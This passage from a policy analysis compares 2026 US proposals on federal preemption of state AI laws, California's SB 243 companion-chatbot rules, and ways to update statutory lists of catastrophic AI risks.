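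The negotiators, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear how broad the override would be. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. A duty of care for those risks would be stricter than anything in the state laws, but it would not justify overriding every state law on AI.

Two proposals on 19 November took the opposite approach. Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in force. Three other members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. Sara Jacobs, one of the three, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office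 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

| Proposal (2026) | Effect on state law | What states could still regulate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Ceiling on "the same frontier safety risks" | Areas beyond frontier safety, such as youth protection |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Three-year ceiling on laws "specifically regulating" model development | Use and deployment, through general or AI-specific laws |
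| FRONTIER Act, July | Permanent ceiling on catastrophic-risk disclosure and audits, and on incident reporting | Deployers, users, harms to minors, and developers in other areas |
| Senate talks, September | Override of state AI laws, extent unpublished | Unclear |
| Trahan's revisions, 19 November | Stronger state laws survive | Anything above the federal minimum |
| SAFE AI Act outline, 19 November | Floor | Anything above the federal minimum |

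Trahan thus moved from a wide ceiling to a floor in about five months. The change may lose her the support of Obernolte, who has long favoured preemption. But a floor has some Republican support. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants to let Utah set its own safeguards. The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas opposed an earlier push for preemption, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

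### Is a national rule worth the price?

A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule that changes the training also changes what people get in Texas. An article in Lawfare, written while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, argued that Congress should override state laws on model development for this reason. The complaint is reasonable, since Texans have no vote in California. It applies much less to laws on deployment, because an employer can give rejected applicants an explanation in Denver without doing the same in Dallas.

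The distinction between development and deployment is hard to apply, however, because a deployer that fine-tunes a model does both. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises the question of where one ends and the other begins.

A stronger argument for federal action, from Bullock, is that states lack the capacity to run a complicated safety regime. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least troublesome. xAI complies with SB 53 using a framework that Bullock describes as cursory. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set a minimum quality for frameworks. But it could also do this under a federal law that sets a floor and lets states add to it, so states' lack of capacity is a reason to have a federal law but not, by itself, a reason to block state laws.

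The lack of a federal law also causes problems. On 12 June, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock isn't sure whether the decision was wise, but he objects that officials had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes and that the company had no proper procedure for contesting it. If Congress will pass a federal law only with a ceiling, refusing the ceiling could lead to more decisions like this.

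Critics of the June draft thought it offered too little in return for preempting state laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made the same objection in the Washington Examiner. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a good test for any of these bills. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the draft in general but wanted to soften its "aggressive auditing regime", which would have given the states weaker auditing in return for the same preemption.

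The two sides are closer than these statements suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes narrow, conditional preemption in its own plan for a federal framework. Bullock would accept a one-to-one exchange, in which federal rules on audits, disclosure and incident reports replace state rules on the same subjects. His main worry about the June draft was that it would block laws that states would otherwise have passed from 2027 to 2029, as models became more capable and legislators more willing to act. Congress can't easily offer a fair exchange for those laws because nobody has written them yet.

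### One law for each harm

Legislators can also get broad coverage without a broad law, by passing a separate statute for each harm. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, deals with companion chatbots. It covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, and it excludes customer-service bots. The duties fall on the *operator*, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to people in California. As enacted, they include the following:

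- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI.
- The operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users to crisis services. It must publish the details.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.
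- From July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it referred users to crisis services.

An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. None of the state frontier laws gives victims a similar right.

Unlike the frontier laws, this law would cover the invented case of the lonely teenager. The start-up behind the companion app would need a protocol, and the family could sue if it had none. Nobody would have to show that 50 people had died or decide what "psychological harm" means in general. A regulator can easily check whether a chatbot shows a reminder after three hours.

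SB 243's precision leaves gaps. The duty to give reminders applies only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that avoids asking about age may avoid the duty. An adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot gets no reminders. The company that trained the underlying model has no duties under the law unless it also operates the chatbot, so if the model tends to encourage self-harm, each operator has to find and contain the problem separately.

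If 20 states each passed a separate law for each of five harms, companies would have 100 statutes to read, many with different definitions of a chatbot, a minor or an operator. A large company can pay lawyers to do that, but a start-up may block users in the strictest states instead.

The choice of harms would also depend on politics. Children have many advocates, and Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. Job applicants who never learn that a tool rejected them are much harder to organise. A legislature that waits for public pressure over each harm may act quickly on chatbots and never regulate hiring tools.

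Congress could reduce the patchwork by passing national laws on single harms. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* describes a proposal that would require chatbots to remind users that they are not humans or professionals. The proposal would broadly preserve generally applicable laws, and one lawyer expected it not to affect state work on AI bias. Companies would follow one national rule on reminders, and states could continue to address other harms.

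Whether single-harm laws survive depends on the exceptions in the federal ceiling. Under the FRONTIER Act, SB 243 would mostly survive because it regulates operators and protects minors. But the annual report it requires covers users of every age, and a company such as OpenAI is both an operator and a developer. OpenAI could argue that the report counts as incident reporting, which only the federal government may require. That argument might well fail, but a federal law could rule it out by limiting the ceiling on incident reporting to catastrophic risks.

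### How could the core change?

If Congress adopts a short list of dangers, the list will need to change as the evidence changes. The table compares four ways to update it.

| Method | Example | Who decides | If the decision-maker does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | SB 53; Great American AI Act draft | Legislature, on an agency's advice | The law stays the same |
| Agency rulemaking | FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce, for some matters | The rules stay the same |
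| Sunset clause | Great American AI Act draft | Congress | Duties and ceiling both expire |
| Open list | EU Code of Practice | Developer, under the AI Office's supervision | The developer must still look for new risks |

Periodic review, which SB 53 uses, is the weakest of these because the agency can only advise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would have required a similar yearly report to Congress, which would have given advice on the definitions of a frontier model and its developers and identified gaps in the agency's powers. The Act would not have required anyone to review whether the list of catastrophic risks was still right.

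An agency can act faster than a legislature, but the FRONTIER Act lets it change only some parts of the law. The Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could make them stricter. The bill itself fixes the list of harms, and the rulemaking section includes no power to add to it. The Under Secretary can raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them.

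This one-way power conflicts with the bill's instruction to set the thresholds to include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Following that instruction would often require lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Under the July text, a company released from its federal duties might not become subject to state duties again, because the ceiling could still shield it from them.

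The EU's law is more flexible. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the compute threshold. The Commission can also add uses to the list of high-risk systems, within the areas the list already covers, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Under the Code of Practice, developers of frontier models have a duty to look for further risks, so the list of risks they address can grow without a new law if they are willing to add to their own work.

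A sunset clause forces a decision by making the law expire. Trahan's office said the three-year limit on preemption in the June draft would force Congress to "remain engaged". The transparency duties would have expired at the same time. Developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks, so the federal requirement would have bound them for about two years.

Counting on Congress to renew such a law on time would be risky. Roll Call reports that political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lets companies share information about cyber threats. If Congress failed to renew an AI law, the federal duties would disappear. The state laws could take effect again if the states had kept them, but agencies and companies would have to restart programmes they had abandoned three years earlier. Congress could instead let only the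 ceiling expire. If it then did nothing, the federal duties would continue as a floor.

### Growing without limit or freezing

People who want a minimal core of duties worry that it will grow. Once a regulator can assess models for biological weapons risks, they fear, every scandal will bring demands to add something else, and the list may eventually include disinformation and political speech. This is a good reason to be careful about letting an agency add duties at will.

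So far, though, the lists of covered harms have shrunk about as often as they have grown. American frontier law added evasion of control after SB 1047 but dropped the catch-all, and the EU's Code dropped discrimination from its main list during drafting. This record covers only about three years, during which AI companies lobbied hard and no AI catastrophe occurred, and a serious disaster could quickly change the pattern.

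The opposite worry is that the list will stay fixed as new harms emerge. Bullock fears that the June draft would lock in a framework that is good for 2026 but inadequate later, because state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. If Congress had enacted a permanent ceiling on state rules in 2023, states might have been unable to respond to the 2026 evidence on AI persuasion.

An outdated federal list is a minor problem if it is a floor, because states can add the missing danger and Congress can copy them when it is ready. Under a ceiling, only Congress or an agency can add it, so a ceiling needs a much better way of changing the list. Yet the July bill combined a permanent ceiling with a fixed list.

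Congress could address both worries by letting an agency add a danger to the law for two years, for testing and reporting only. The addition would lapse unless Congress voted to keep it. The power to halt a model would remain limited to the dangers in the statute, and the law could forbid the agency to add anything based on the political opinions a model expresses. Within months of a study like the one in June 2026, the agency could require developers to measure how persuasive their chatbots are, but it could not use the results to block a model's release.
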